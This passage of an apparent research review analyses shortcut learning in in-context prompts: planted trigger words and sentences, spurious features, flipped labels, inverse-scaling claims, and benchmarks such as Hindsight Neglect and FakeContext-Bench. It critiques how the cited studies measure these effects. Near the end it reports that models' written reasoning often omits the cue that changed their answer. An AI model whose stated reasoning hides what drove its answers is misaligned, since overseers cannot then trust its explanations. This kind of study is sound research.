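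The account is also consistent with the sharp drop in Qwen3-8B when the last "dog" label is replaced with "cat". With the 5% error rate used earlier, this replacement makes the demonstrations 19 times as probable under the rule "always answer cat", which can easily reverse the answer.

Liu's better evidence is that a single "dog" example helped at the end of the prompt but not at the beginning. A learner that treats the demonstrations as independent examples of one fixed rule should reach the same conclusion in either order. The effect of position therefore counts against the simplest Bayesian model, though not against one that allows the rule to change partway through a text.

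### Training on examples that contain a shortcut

If a prior preference decides between rules that fit equally well, that preference may come from training. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to classify new inputs from labelled examples in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024). Their 80-million-parameter model mostly received images, converted into lists of numbers, instead of text. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but the background (sea or land) usually matches the bird.

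In ordinary training, the examples and the new image come from the same biased set. The background helps predict the new image's label as much as it does the examples' labels, so training doesn't discourage the model from using it. The resulting model was considerably less accurate on birds against the unusual background. It also ignored the examples, doing about as well with two as with 512, because it had memorised the one task it was trained on. Harutyunyan and colleagues also found both weaknesses in a text task where negation words accompany contradictions.

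Their remedy had two main parts. First, they shuffled the positions of the numbers representing an image, differently for each sequence of examples, so the model could no longer memorise the task. This alone left a gap of about 5 points between typical and unusual combinations of bird and background. Second, they kept the bias in the examples but chose the new images equally from all four combinations, so relying on the background caused errors during training. This second change made a large difference when they strengthened the background signal, but it requires someone to know the misleading feature and mark it in the training data.

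The protection was narrow. After training on the original Waterbirds images, the model scored 100% on the typical combinations and 0% on the unusual ones when the background signal was stronger. When the task was to identify the background, its accuracy was only 58.5%, even though the type of bird was no longer a misleading cue. The model had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds rather than to use the examples to recognise a misleading cue.

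Training on many artificial tasks with different misleading features worked better. The model then handled animal categories it had not seen in training, as well as the original Waterbirds task. Harutyunyan and colleagues sometimes had the model predict the label of an example already in the sequence, which encourages induction heads. This sped up early learning and modestly improved accuracy, so the ability to copy labels is not harmful in itself. But the model still failed completely on the strengthened version of Waterbirds, and it handled the added background signal only up to about 40% of the average size of an image's representation.

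## Comparing small and large models of one family

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models lose more accuracy to shortcuts than smaller ones, but their figures only partly support this. Such a pattern is an example of inverse scaling, in which results get worse as models get larger. If this were true in general, switching to a larger model would make the shortcut problem worse, even though larger models usually do better on a given task.

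### The trigger results, size by size

Each cell below gives the shortcut drop in percentage points, first with the word trigger and then with the sentence trigger. The averages cover the three review datasets.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | SST2 | MR | CR | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1% | 0.2 / 4.1 | 0.9 / 8.2 | 2.0 / 42.5 | 1.0 / 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3% | 51.1 / 48.1 | 41.5 / 52.7 | 8.6 / 49.7 | 33.7 / 50.2 |
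| OPT-1.3B | 87.8% | 5.8 / 21.8 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 7.8 / 49.8 | 9.9 / 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3% | 0.8 / 27.4 | 13.7 / 17.4 | 3.8 / 58.6 | 6.1 / 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0% | 8.5 / 23.6 | 12.5 / 20.1 | 5.4 / 49.2 | 8.8 / 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3% | 20.6 / 33.7 | 15.6 / 31.2 | 24.4 / 34.6 | 20.2 / 33.2 |

With the word trigger, the average drop in the OPT family does not rise between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. It then more than doubles at 13 billion, so the whole trend depends on the 13B model. The paper's opening chart makes the trend look steadier than it is because it shows SST2 results for only the three largest OPT models. In those results, the 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models lost 0.8, 8.5 and 20.6 points with the word trigger. The 1.3B model, which the chart omits, lost 5.8 points, more than the 2.7B model.

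With the sentence trigger, the average loss is nearly the same across the OPT models, but OPT-13B lost the most on both sets of film reviews and by far the least on product reviews. Adding the social media posts in OLID changes the averages little. The four OPT averages become 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points with the word trigger, and 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 with the sentence trigger.

Some of OPT-13B's larger drop comes from damage that the trigger does to the prompt. If we measure the drops for word triggers from the prompt-only control instead of from clean accuracy, they are 11.9, 5.8, 8.4 and 18.4 points, and the gap between the smallest and largest model shrinks from 10.3 to 6.5 points. Tang and colleagues report no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether 6.5 points is more than noise. They also do not say whether every model received the same ten prompts or each had its own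 best ten.

In slot filling, by contrast, larger OPT models generally lost less accuracy. Averaged over both tasks and both kinds of mark, the losses from the smallest model to the largest were 9.2, 8.5, 4.4 and 5.5 points. OPT-13B lost less than OPT-1.3B in all four combinations of task and mark. With the word mark around directors' names, the drop shrank with each increase in model size, from 15.6 points to 13.9, 6.8 and 6.6. Clean accuracy on directors was almost the same at every size (81% to 83%), so differences in ability don't explain why the drop shrank.

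Tang and colleagues report inverse scaling in both classification and information extraction, but in extraction only the two GPT-2 models show it, and only in three of four comparisons.

### Accuracy that a model does not have

GPT2-base was at chance level even without a trigger, so it had much less accuracy to lose than the large GPT-2 model. This may partly explain why the GPT-2 pair seems to offer the strongest evidence for inverse scaling, with an average word drop of 1.0 points in the small model and 33.7 in the large one.

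A simple model shows how this headroom problem distorts comparisons. Suppose that a trigger overrides a model's usual answer on a share q of the test reviews and leaves the other answers alone. If clean accuracy is a, accuracy falls to (1 − q)a, and

$$\text{drop} = a - (1 - q)\,a = q\,a$$

If two models follow the trigger equally often, with q = 40%, one with a clean accuracy of 50% loses 20 points and one with 95% loses 38. The second looks almost twice as susceptible only because it is better at the task.

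Dividing the drop by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of q. With the word trigger, the estimate is 2% for GPT2-base and 54% for GPT2-large. With the sentence trigger, it is 36% and 81%. The larger model's higher clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the whole gap. On SST2, the word trigger lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by 51.1 points, which is more than GPT2-base's entire clean accuracy.

An estimate of q means little for a model that performs at chance, because the model may be guessing or giving the same label every time. If it already answers "positive" to everything, a trigger for "positive" would have no measurable effect, while a trigger for "negative" might have a large one. The GPT-2 results are weak evidence about scale because they cover only two sizes, one of which could not do the task.

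Among the OPT models, clean accuracy varies much less, and dividing by it changes little. The estimates of q are 11%, 7%, 10% and 22% with the word, and 34%, 40%, 34% and 36% with the sentence.

The models rank differently by how often their answers follow the trigger. If the anti-shortcut accuracies cover only reviews with a trigger, as GPT2-large's results suggest, every wrong answer follows the trigger. On that assumption, the OPT models followed the sentence trigger on 42%, 49%, 41% and 40% of reviews. OPT-13B has the lowest share, although its average drop is the second largest. With the word trigger, the shares are 22%, 21%, 19% and 27%, so OPT-13B is still the most susceptible to that trigger.

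Differences between families can also outweigh size. GPT2-large has fewer parameters than any of the OPT models, yet its average drop is larger than any of theirs with both triggers. Ordering all six models by size would show no clear trend in the drop.

### Accuracy that cannot fall below zero

Liu's test with eight identical labels has the opposite problem. Accuracy with the misleading prompt was 0% or 1% in five of the six models, so the gap to the balanced control nearly equals the control accuracy. Qwen3-8B has the largest gap because its control accuracy was highest.

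Liu's caption for a second comparison says that larger models show "stronger fixation". The gaps in points were:

| Model | Animal | Sentiment | Temperature | Size of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 84 | 87 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each model comes from a different family, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama matches the 8-billion-parameter Qwen on two of the four tasks. A gap of 100 points is the maximum, so these results could not show a stronger effect in Qwen even if there were one.

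Comparisons within a family do little to support the caption. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy with identical labels rose from 0% to 12%, and the gap narrowed from 51 to 48 points. Between Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-4B, the gap widened from 53 to 69 points because the larger model did better in the control, while accuracy with identical labels barely changed (0% and 1%). When Liu reversed the labels, so that all demonstrations were labeled "dog" and the descriptions were of cats, Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters scored 0%, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 10%. If these small differences are real, they suggest that larger models are slightly more resistant.

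Models that all score zero can still be compared by the probability they give the right word. In the task with four animals, when every label was "cat", this probability averaged 4.7% in Pythia-1B, 0.6% in Llama-3.2-1B and 1.2% in Qwen3-8B, which puts the largest model between the two small ones. A milder prompt, such as the one with seven "cat" labels out of eight, would also leave room for scores to differ.

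Liu calls the effect of alternating labels "scale-emergent" but gives no figures on this test for Pythia models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. These smaller models may have been unaffected by the alternation, or they may have been unable to name the animals in the control.

### How to make the comparison fairer

Most of these problems have simple remedies:

1. Take several sizes from one family, either all base models or all instruction-tuned. Two sizes cannot distinguish a trend from one unusual model, and even with four, the result may depend on the largest.
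2. Give every model the same demonstrations in the same orders, with the same test inputs. Choosing the best prompts for each model separately changes the prompt along with the size.
3. Exclude any model that does not clearly beat chance on clean inputs. With 500 test reviews split evenly between two classes, that means an accuracy of at least about 54.4%.
4. Report how often the answers follow the cue beside the drop, and run the two controls for every model. If accuracy approaches zero, weaken the cue or compare probabilities.
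5. Repeat the test over several seeds, each of which fixes a random choice and order of demonstrations, and report the spread.

The third step has a precedent in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), where Kossen, Gal and Rainforth compared correct labels with flipped ones. They greyed out every result in which the model did not significantly beat chance with the correct labels. They also averaged over 100 runs and gave standard errors.

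The large spreads in Liu's balanced controls show why several seeds matter. If the spreads for Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B (35 and 39 points) are standard deviations over 10 to 20 seeds, each average has a standard error of about 8 to 12 points. The 5-point difference between the two models is then smaller than either standard error and could easily be due to chance.

An invented example shows why the drop needs a second measure beside it. Both models classify the same negative reviews, and the trigger points to "positive":

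| Measure (invented figures) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 65% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the trigger | 45% | 70% |
| Shortcut drop | 20 points | 25 points |
| Answers that follow the cue | 55% | 30% |
| Right answers lost to the cue | 31% | 26% |

The drop makes the large model look more susceptible than the small one, while the other two measures make it look less so. The share of answers that follow the cue exaggerates the difference, because the small model would have labelled 35% of these reviews "positive" anyway. The last row avoids this by giving the share of answers that were right without the trigger and became wrong with it. The table is based on the assumption that the trigger corrected no mistakes. A tester who keeps each model's answers can count the changes directly.

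### Flipped labels

Demonstration labels that contradict what a model would otherwise predict give clearer evidence that size changes how it uses a prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested five model families on six two-class datasets. They used 16 demonstrations per class and flipped an increasing share of the demonstration labels, but left the test labels unchanged.

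When every label in the demonstrations is flipped, a model that follows the demonstrations should score below chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped labels. Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of small models changed little and often stayed at or above chance.

The original GPT-3 complicates the claim about size because its largest version has 175 billion parameters, yet its accuracy fell only to about chance even with every label flipped. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore counted all GPT-3 models as "small", which makes the claim partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so their ranking by size is an assumption. PaLM is better evidence because its three base models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, share training data and procedure.

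Headroom matters even more here than in a trigger test. A model that reverses all its answers goes from accuracy a to 1 − a, so its largest possible drop by pure reversal is

$$a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

On a task with two labels, a model that reverses all its predictions loses 20 points if its accuracy with correct labels is 60%, and 80.6 points if it is 90.3%. text-davinci-002 started at 90.3% and lost 67.8 points, or 84% of the drop from a full reversal. The smaller models in the study were less accurate with correct labels, so some of their apparent stability may reflect weaker performance on the task.

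Instruction tuning changed the outcome for models of the same size. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance at any size, even when all labels were flipped. But text-davinci-002, which is also instruction-tuned, readily followed flipped labels, so the effect must depend on how developers tune a model.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", which forces a model to learn the labels from the demonstrations. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. On RTE, an entailment dataset, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance, while PaLM-540B scored well above it. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B and nearly matched PaLM-62B.

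These results suggest that larger models are better at learning whatever link the demonstrations show. That ability does not determine which link they will use when two fit the demonstrations, as sentiment and "water" both do in the toy prompt.

### More features, more noise

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason why larger models might be easier to distract. It analyses two models simple enough to solve exactly. The first is a single attention layer, without the usual nonlinear step, that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt.

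The inputs vary along d independent directions, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. As a stand-in for model size, Shi and colleagues use the rank r, the number of directions that the attention layer can take into account. The best possible model of rank r gives direction i the weight

$$v_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i + \sum_j \lambda_j} & \text{if } i \le r \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } i > r \end{cases}$$

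A small model uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most, while a large model uses every direction, including those that contribute little to the answer. Noise spread over all directions therefore affects the large model more.

According to the formula, label noise adds an error variance proportional to (v_iλ_i)² for each direction the model uses. With N = 20 and variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, the three directions contribute 0.80, 0.58 and 0.23. A model of rank 3 therefore picks up about twice as much label noise as one of rank 1. But the rank-1 model ignores directions that account for 24% of the variance in the true answers, so the larger, rank-3 model may still be more accurate.

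In their second analysis, Shi and colleagues study a two-layer model on a classification task, measuring size by the number of attention heads. They reach the same conclusion, and they describe their experiments with Llama models on five language tasks as preliminary support.

Applying this theory to shortcuts requires an extra assumption, because the planted trigger "water" predicts the label perfectly in the demonstrations and so is not noise. If the trigger is a minor feature of the text, a small model may miss it and a large one may use it, as inverse scaling would require. If it is one of the most prominent features, the small model will keep it and may ignore sentiment instead. Without a measurement of how prominent the trigger is inside each model, the theory is compatible with either result.

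### Familiar biases in Llama models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide the other main evidence for inverse scaling in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*. They built the benchmark Shortcut Suite and ran it on models including Llama 2 chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Three of its tests use sentence pairs from HANS, in which the second sentence repeats words from the first but does not always follow from it.

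In the word-overlap test, for example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not entail "The actor encouraged the lawyer". In the subsequence test, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. In the constituent test, it is a complete grammatical unit, such as "The student waited" from a sentence that begins with "Unless". The table shows accuracy after three demonstrations, first on pairs with entailment and then on pairs without:

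| Model | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% / 75.3% | 53.3% / 59.5% | 55.9% / 33.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.5% / 48.5% | 87.3% / 12.4% | 92.4% / 12.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |

The 70B model answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. The overlap between the sentences is a plausible cause, because the model did not do this on ordinary inference data. There it got 57.8% right across three equally common classes, whereas a constant answer would get 33.3%.

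The 7B model's higher scores on pairs without entailment are weaker evidence that it resists the cue than they appear. It got only 40.2% right on ordinary data, and without demonstrations it chose "neutral" too often. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" presumably counts as correct whenever there is no entailment. A model that leans towards "neutral" would then score well on these pairs whether or not it resists the cue.

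The same weakness affects the comparison on negation words. Yuan and colleagues added irrelevant but true statements, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence. After three demonstrations, the Llama 2 models lost 3.2, 8.8 and 12.6 points, from smallest to largest. But the 7B model started only about 7 points above chance.

The trend also depends on the prompt. Without demonstrations, the smallest model scored 46.4% on subsequence pairs without entailment, the 13B model scored 6.0%, and the 70B model scored 53.8%. The models ranked in the same order on the constituent test. When the prompts included demonstrations and asked for written reasoning before the answer, the 70B model did best on two of the three kinds of pair without entailment.

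Yuan and colleagues compared the 8B and 70B models of the newer Llama 3 family without demonstrations. The larger model did much worse on constituent pairs without entailment (11.1% against 40.1%) and somewhat worse on subsequence pairs (39.9% against 48.3%). It did better on word overlap (96.8% against 89.2%).

Most of the cues in Shortcut Suite are known biases of inference datasets, and nobody planted them in the demonstrations. The few-shot prompts contained three random examples from MultiNLI, an ordinary inference dataset. The results therefore mainly concern tendencies that the models already had, which the demonstrations may have strengthened or weakened. The Llama 3 comparison used no demonstrations, so it cannot show a shortcut learned from the prompt.

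GPT-3.5's score on sentence pairs with overlapping words but no entailment depended heavily on the demonstrations. It scored 83.8% with no demonstrations, 38.7% with examples from MultiNLI, and 90.3% with examples from the shortcut datasets themselves. The gap of nearly 52 points between the two sets of examples is larger than many of the differences between model sizes, so a size comparison that uses only one set may reflect the choice of examples more than the effect of scale.

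### Does scale help?

Song and colleagues state in their survey that increasing a model's size does not mitigate shortcut learning, and that larger models are more prone to both instinctive and acquired shortcuts. Of the eight works they cite for this, four concern other problems: words that occur together in pretraining text, the frequency of terms in that text, prompt formatting, and models that answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. A fifth is Shortcut Suite. These works can support a claim about instinctive shortcuts, but they provide little evidence about cues that a model learns from demonstrations.

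The first half of the statement is reasonable if it means that size alone does not remove the problem. Without a meaningless sentence, OPT-13B was the most accurate of the OPT models, but adding one still reduced its accuracy by about a third.

The effect of model size varies with the type of shortcut. In the OPT family, the word trigger did more harm at 13 billion parameters, the sentence trigger did about equal harm at every size, and the marks in slot filling did less harm to larger models. In tests with a skewed mix of labels, such as the one in the *Salamandra Technical Report*, larger models were more robust.

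Song and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on a study which found that larger models can learn new links between inputs and labels from additional demonstrations, while smaller ones cannot. Adding more shortcuts to the prompt would then affect larger models more. But the same ability should help them learn from a demonstration that contradicts the shortcut, such as a hostile review that ends in "water" and is labelled "negative". Adding one such review to the same prompt at every model size would test whether larger models also stop using a shortcut more readily.

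## Misleading examples and the most capable models

A model that cannot do the intended task has to base its answer on something else, so a shortcut may lose its influence once the model can do the task. Early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 submissions. Two of the winning tasks use demonstrations that are correct but misleading. Because the judges selected tasks for inverse scaling, the winners are evidence that it can occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

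### A good outcome from a bad bet

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. The answer should depend on the bet's expected value, which is the average result if the person took the same bet many times. In one demonstration, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He loses $900, and the label is "N" for no. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He earns $250, and the label is "Y". In all ten demonstrations in the prompt, the bettor wins if the expected value is positive and loses if it is negative.

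The test question breaks this pattern. David now has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to earn $5. The expected value in dollars is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

The right answer is therefore "N", although David won. The rule "Y if the bettor won" fits all ten demonstrations but gives "Y" here, so it is a shortcut in the strict sense. The cue is a natural part of the text, unlike "water". Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item they sampled, so the question isn't ambiguous to people.

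A right answer shows only that the model did not follow the outcome. In the three bets quoted here, the rule "N if a loss is more likely than a gain" also gives the right answers, and it needs no multiplication.

Small models scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy fell below chance once training reached roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, and the larger DeepMind and Anthropic models did clearly worse than the smaller ones.

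### Three stages

McKenzie and colleagues explain such results in three stages. The smallest models can apply neither rule, so they guess. Medium-sized models can apply the easy rule, here judging by the outcome, so they consistently give wrong answers. The largest models can apply the intended rule. Accuracy therefore falls with model size and then rises again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

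Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used over four times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The table shows their accuracy on Hindsight Neglect:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| One random solved item added | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
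| One fixed solved item added | 54.0% | 14.0% | 61.3% | 86.7% |
| The same fixed item, with written reasoning | 54.9% | 56.5% | 90.8% | 97.1% |

The first row has the predicted shape, but accuracy alone cannot show which rule a model used. Suppose a model judges a share t of the test bets by expected value and a share e by outcome, and guesses the rest without favouring either answer. Its accuracy is then

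$$t + \frac{1 - t - e}{2} = \frac{1 + t - e}{2}$$

The 8B model judged 20.0% of the bets correctly by value and followed the outcome on the other 80.0%. For the 62B model, the two shares were closer, at 44.8% and 55.2%. It may have been guessing, or it may have used each rule about half the time.

Testing the model on bets whose outcome matches their expected value would distinguish these possibilities, because accuracy on them is (1 + t + e)/2. If the 62B model got 95% of them right, it would be using expected value on about 40% of bets and the outcome on about 50%. A score near 55% would mean it was mostly guessing. Wei and colleagues did not run such a test, and they call their explanation speculative.

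The second row gives some evidence on whether larger models give up a shortcut more readily when a demonstration contradicts it. The added item is a complete Hindsight Neglect prompt, including its final question and the right answer. The model sees 21 solved bets, and the outcome and the expected value disagree in only one of them. Adding this item raised accuracy by 17.7 points in the 62B model but only 1.3 points in the 8B model. The 540B model's accuracy was already high and fell by 4.2 points, which could be chance. These results support the idea that larger models learn more from a counterexample, but they come from one task and one model family, and the added item also doubled the length of the prompt.

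Two details weaken the case for a general U-shape. First, the 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the fall from 1B to 8B may not be an effect of size alone. The recovery from 8B to 540B is better evidence of an effect of size. Second, recovery does not begin at a fixed scale. DeepMind's largest Gopher and Chinchilla models were trained with nearly twice as much computation as PaLM-62B, but McKenzie and colleagues report strong inverse scaling for them.

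OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also presents Hindsight Neglect as a case where the trend reverses. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. This fits the third stage, but they doubt whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models. They also could not tell whether the version tested had been trained with human feedback, so the improvement may not be due to size.

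### Copying the last answer

The other prize task with misleading demonstrations, Repetitive Algebra, fits the three stages less well. In a typical prompt, nine simple equations have the answer 39, the tenth has the answer 35, and the test equation has the answer 39. The model chooses between 39 and 35, and it is wrong if it copies the most recent answer.

Because a model can get the right answer by copying the most frequent one, a high score is hard to interpret. In McKenzie and colleagues' printed example, the test equation uses the same numbers as the ninth demonstration, and a model could also copy the answer from that line. Neither form of copying fits all ten demonstrations, so the task is closer to a test of recency bias than to a strict shortcut.

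PaLM's accuracy rose at every step, from 22.0% at 1B to 39.9%, 44.6% and 90.6% at 540B. The account predicts that the smallest model would guess, but it chose the wrong answer 78% of the time. Perhaps copying the last answer is so easy that even a 1B model starts in the second stage. That would make the result consistent with the account, but it would also make the account harder to refute, because both a rising curve and a U-shaped one would then support it.

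Among other model families, Anthropic's models, GPT-3 and Gopher got worse with size, while OPT mostly improved or followed a U-shaped curve. GPT-4 was almost always right.

These results are out of date. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on both tasks, and most scores were nearly perfect. The items had been public for years by then, so the models may have seen them in training. Either way, the two tasks can no longer be used to distinguish between leading models.

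### Demonstrations of a false rule

A newer benchmark gives models far more chances to make errors. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published FakeContext-Bench, the source of the false rules in their neuron experiment. It has 3,500 items, made up of five versions of each of 700 false theories in seven subjects. Li and colleagues took 200 theories from internet pseudoscience and invented the other 500 in the same style.

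In one item, the user claims to have discovered a "motion force" equal to mass times final velocity divided by time. Three demonstrations apply this law consistently. The question then gives an object of 4 kg that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds, and asks for its actual average net force. The two rules give

$$\text{false rule: } \frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24 \text{ N} \qquad \text{physics: } \frac{4 \times (18 - 12)}{3} = 8 \text{ N}$$

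The main measure, which Li and colleagues call the Reality Rate, is the number of true answers divided by the number of answers that match either rule. It leaves out answers that match neither:

| Model | True answer | False-rule answer | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 20.6% | 53.9% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B base | 23.1% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base | 19.3% | 60.7% | 20.1% | 24.1% |
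| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to give the true answer more often than the false one. The leading models should be able to calculate 8 N, so their errors do not look like the second stage of the earlier account, in which a model cannot yet apply the intended rule. A model may be able to apply both rules and still follow the one in the demonstrations.

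### Does size make it worse?

Li and colleagues describe an overall inverse-scaling trend in the Qwen3 base models. Between the 0.6B and 14B versions, accuracy on ICLEval, a benchmark of ordinary in-context learning, rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. This decline depends on the 14B model, however. The 8B model scored about 25 points higher than the 0.6B model on ICLEval, but its Reality Rate was almost the same, at 27.51%.

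The 8B and 14B models each followed the false rule on about 60.7% of items. The 14B model gave fewer true answers and more answers that matched neither rule. The Reality Rate does not show this because it excludes answers that matched neither rule.

Chance might also account for part of the gap. If a model tends to answer all five versions of a theory alike, the benchmark contains closer to 700 independent items than 3,500, and the 3.4-point difference between the 8B and 14B models is only about 1.3 standard errors. Comparing the two models item by item could reduce the standard error.

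Symbol tuning, which further trains a model on demonstrations with arbitrary label words, gives stronger evidence that better in-context learning can increase reliance on a false rule. It raised Qwen3-14B's ICLEval accuracy from 72.25% to 77.16%, but it also raised false-rule answers from 60.7% to 76.0% and lowered the Reality Rate to 8.3%. Li and colleagues propose a different training method, J-ICL, to avoid this trade-off.

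Removing the demonstrations from the prompt raised the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models by 29.83 points on average, while removing only the user's statement of the theory raised it by 7.53 points. Removing both raised it by 43.82 points, more than the sum of the separate effects, so either one can partly sustain the error without the other.

Even then, the average rate was only about 70%. Some answers therefore matched the false rule when nothing in the prompt suggested it, probably because many of the false theories resemble common mistakes. The benchmark counts these answers as following the context. Li and colleagues ran this comparison only on the Qwen3 base models, so it is unclear how many of the leading models' errors the demonstrations caused.

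### What counts as an error here

FakeContext-Bench tests the wrong-label case rather than shortcut learning in the strict sense. A model could do badly on false theories but still ignore a cue such as "water", or the reverse.

A user who supplies three consistent examples may also want the model to follow them. The "motion force" prompt describes the term as an object's "actual average net force", and the question uses the same phrase. An answer of 24 could therefore follow the user's definition. The most useful reply might give both numbers and explain the difference, but the scoring has no category for that.

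When a reply mentions both the true and the false answer, an automatic scorer looks for the model's final choice. Li and colleagues checked 100 such replies by hand. The scorer was right on all 43 that settled on the false answer, but it recorded 7 of the 54 that settled on the true answer as choosing the false one. This error lowers the Reality Rate, especially for models that often mention both answers.

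Redefine, another of the prize tasks, rewards the opposite behaviour, which is following the prompt. For example, a prompt might redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit, and the right answer is 4. PaLM's accuracy fell from 71.5% at 1B to 44.1% at 540B, so the larger models followed the prompt less. With one solved example added, accuracy was between 64.8% and 69.1% at every size. A general claim about whether larger models follow the prompt more or less therefore has to specify what the prompt contains and when following it is correct.

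### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another chance to notice a misleading cue. On Hindsight Neglect, Wei and colleagues tested models using a fixed solved example with and without a written explanation. Adding the explanation, which the models then imitated, raised accuracy from 14.0% to 56.5% at 8B and from 61.3% to 90.8% at 62B (last two rows of the PaLM table).

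The 8B model no longer consistently followed the outcome, but its accuracy was only slightly above 50%, so it probably still could not judge the bets well. The explanation also demonstrated the intended method, so the gain cannot be attributed to longer reasoning alone. On Repetitive Algebra, the same change lowered the 540B model's accuracy from 79.3% to 64.5%. Part of that loss may be due to scoring, because the models had to write an exact answer instead of choosing between two.

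Gema and colleagues varied the length of models' reasoning, either by asking for different numbers of tokens or by comparing short and long answers to the same question. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra hardly changed. Most scores were already close to 100%, so the test could not have shown much benefit from longer reasoning.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor of grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without demonstrations, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse when told to reason for longer, but Qwen3-32B improved, and most models showed no clear trend when they chose how long to reason.

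When the prompt included 8 or 16 students and their grades as demonstrations, every model made smaller errors. The errors also stopped growing with the length of the reasoning in every model except o3-mini.

Unlike in the toy prompt, the misleading idea here came from the models, and the randomly drawn demonstrations corrected it. The models' written reasoning suggests that they based their predictions on the grades of the most similar students. The same strategy could make predictions worse if the chosen students' grades happened to rise with sleep. Gema and colleagues did not test such biased demonstrations.

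*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes copy steps, and even the conclusion, from a demonstration that shares wording with the new question. In the paper's example, both problems mention the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration splits them into two groups that each sum to about 18, and the model reuses that step in a problem about divisibility by 22. If the new problem uses each digit once, the two sums must be 18, so the example is better evidence that the model copied reasoning than that it got a wrong result.

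Reasoning may also weaken the effect of demonstrations, whether they teach the intended task or a shortcut. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) attributes some failures of written reasoning to the text it inserts between the demonstrations and the answer. Moving the reasoning before the demonstrations improved performance substantially. By the same logic, long reasoning might reduce the influence of a cue such as "water". Testing this would require a planted cue, several lengths of reasoning and a task the model does not already do perfectly.

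A model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether a cue affected its answer, because the reasoning often leaves the cue out. In the test with black squares beside the correct options, Chua and Evans checked how often a model mentioned the square after switching to the marked answer. Gemini did so in 35% of cases, DeepSeek R1 in 25%, a Qwen reasoning model in 17% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, in 3%.

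## Reducing reliance on shortcuts in a prompt

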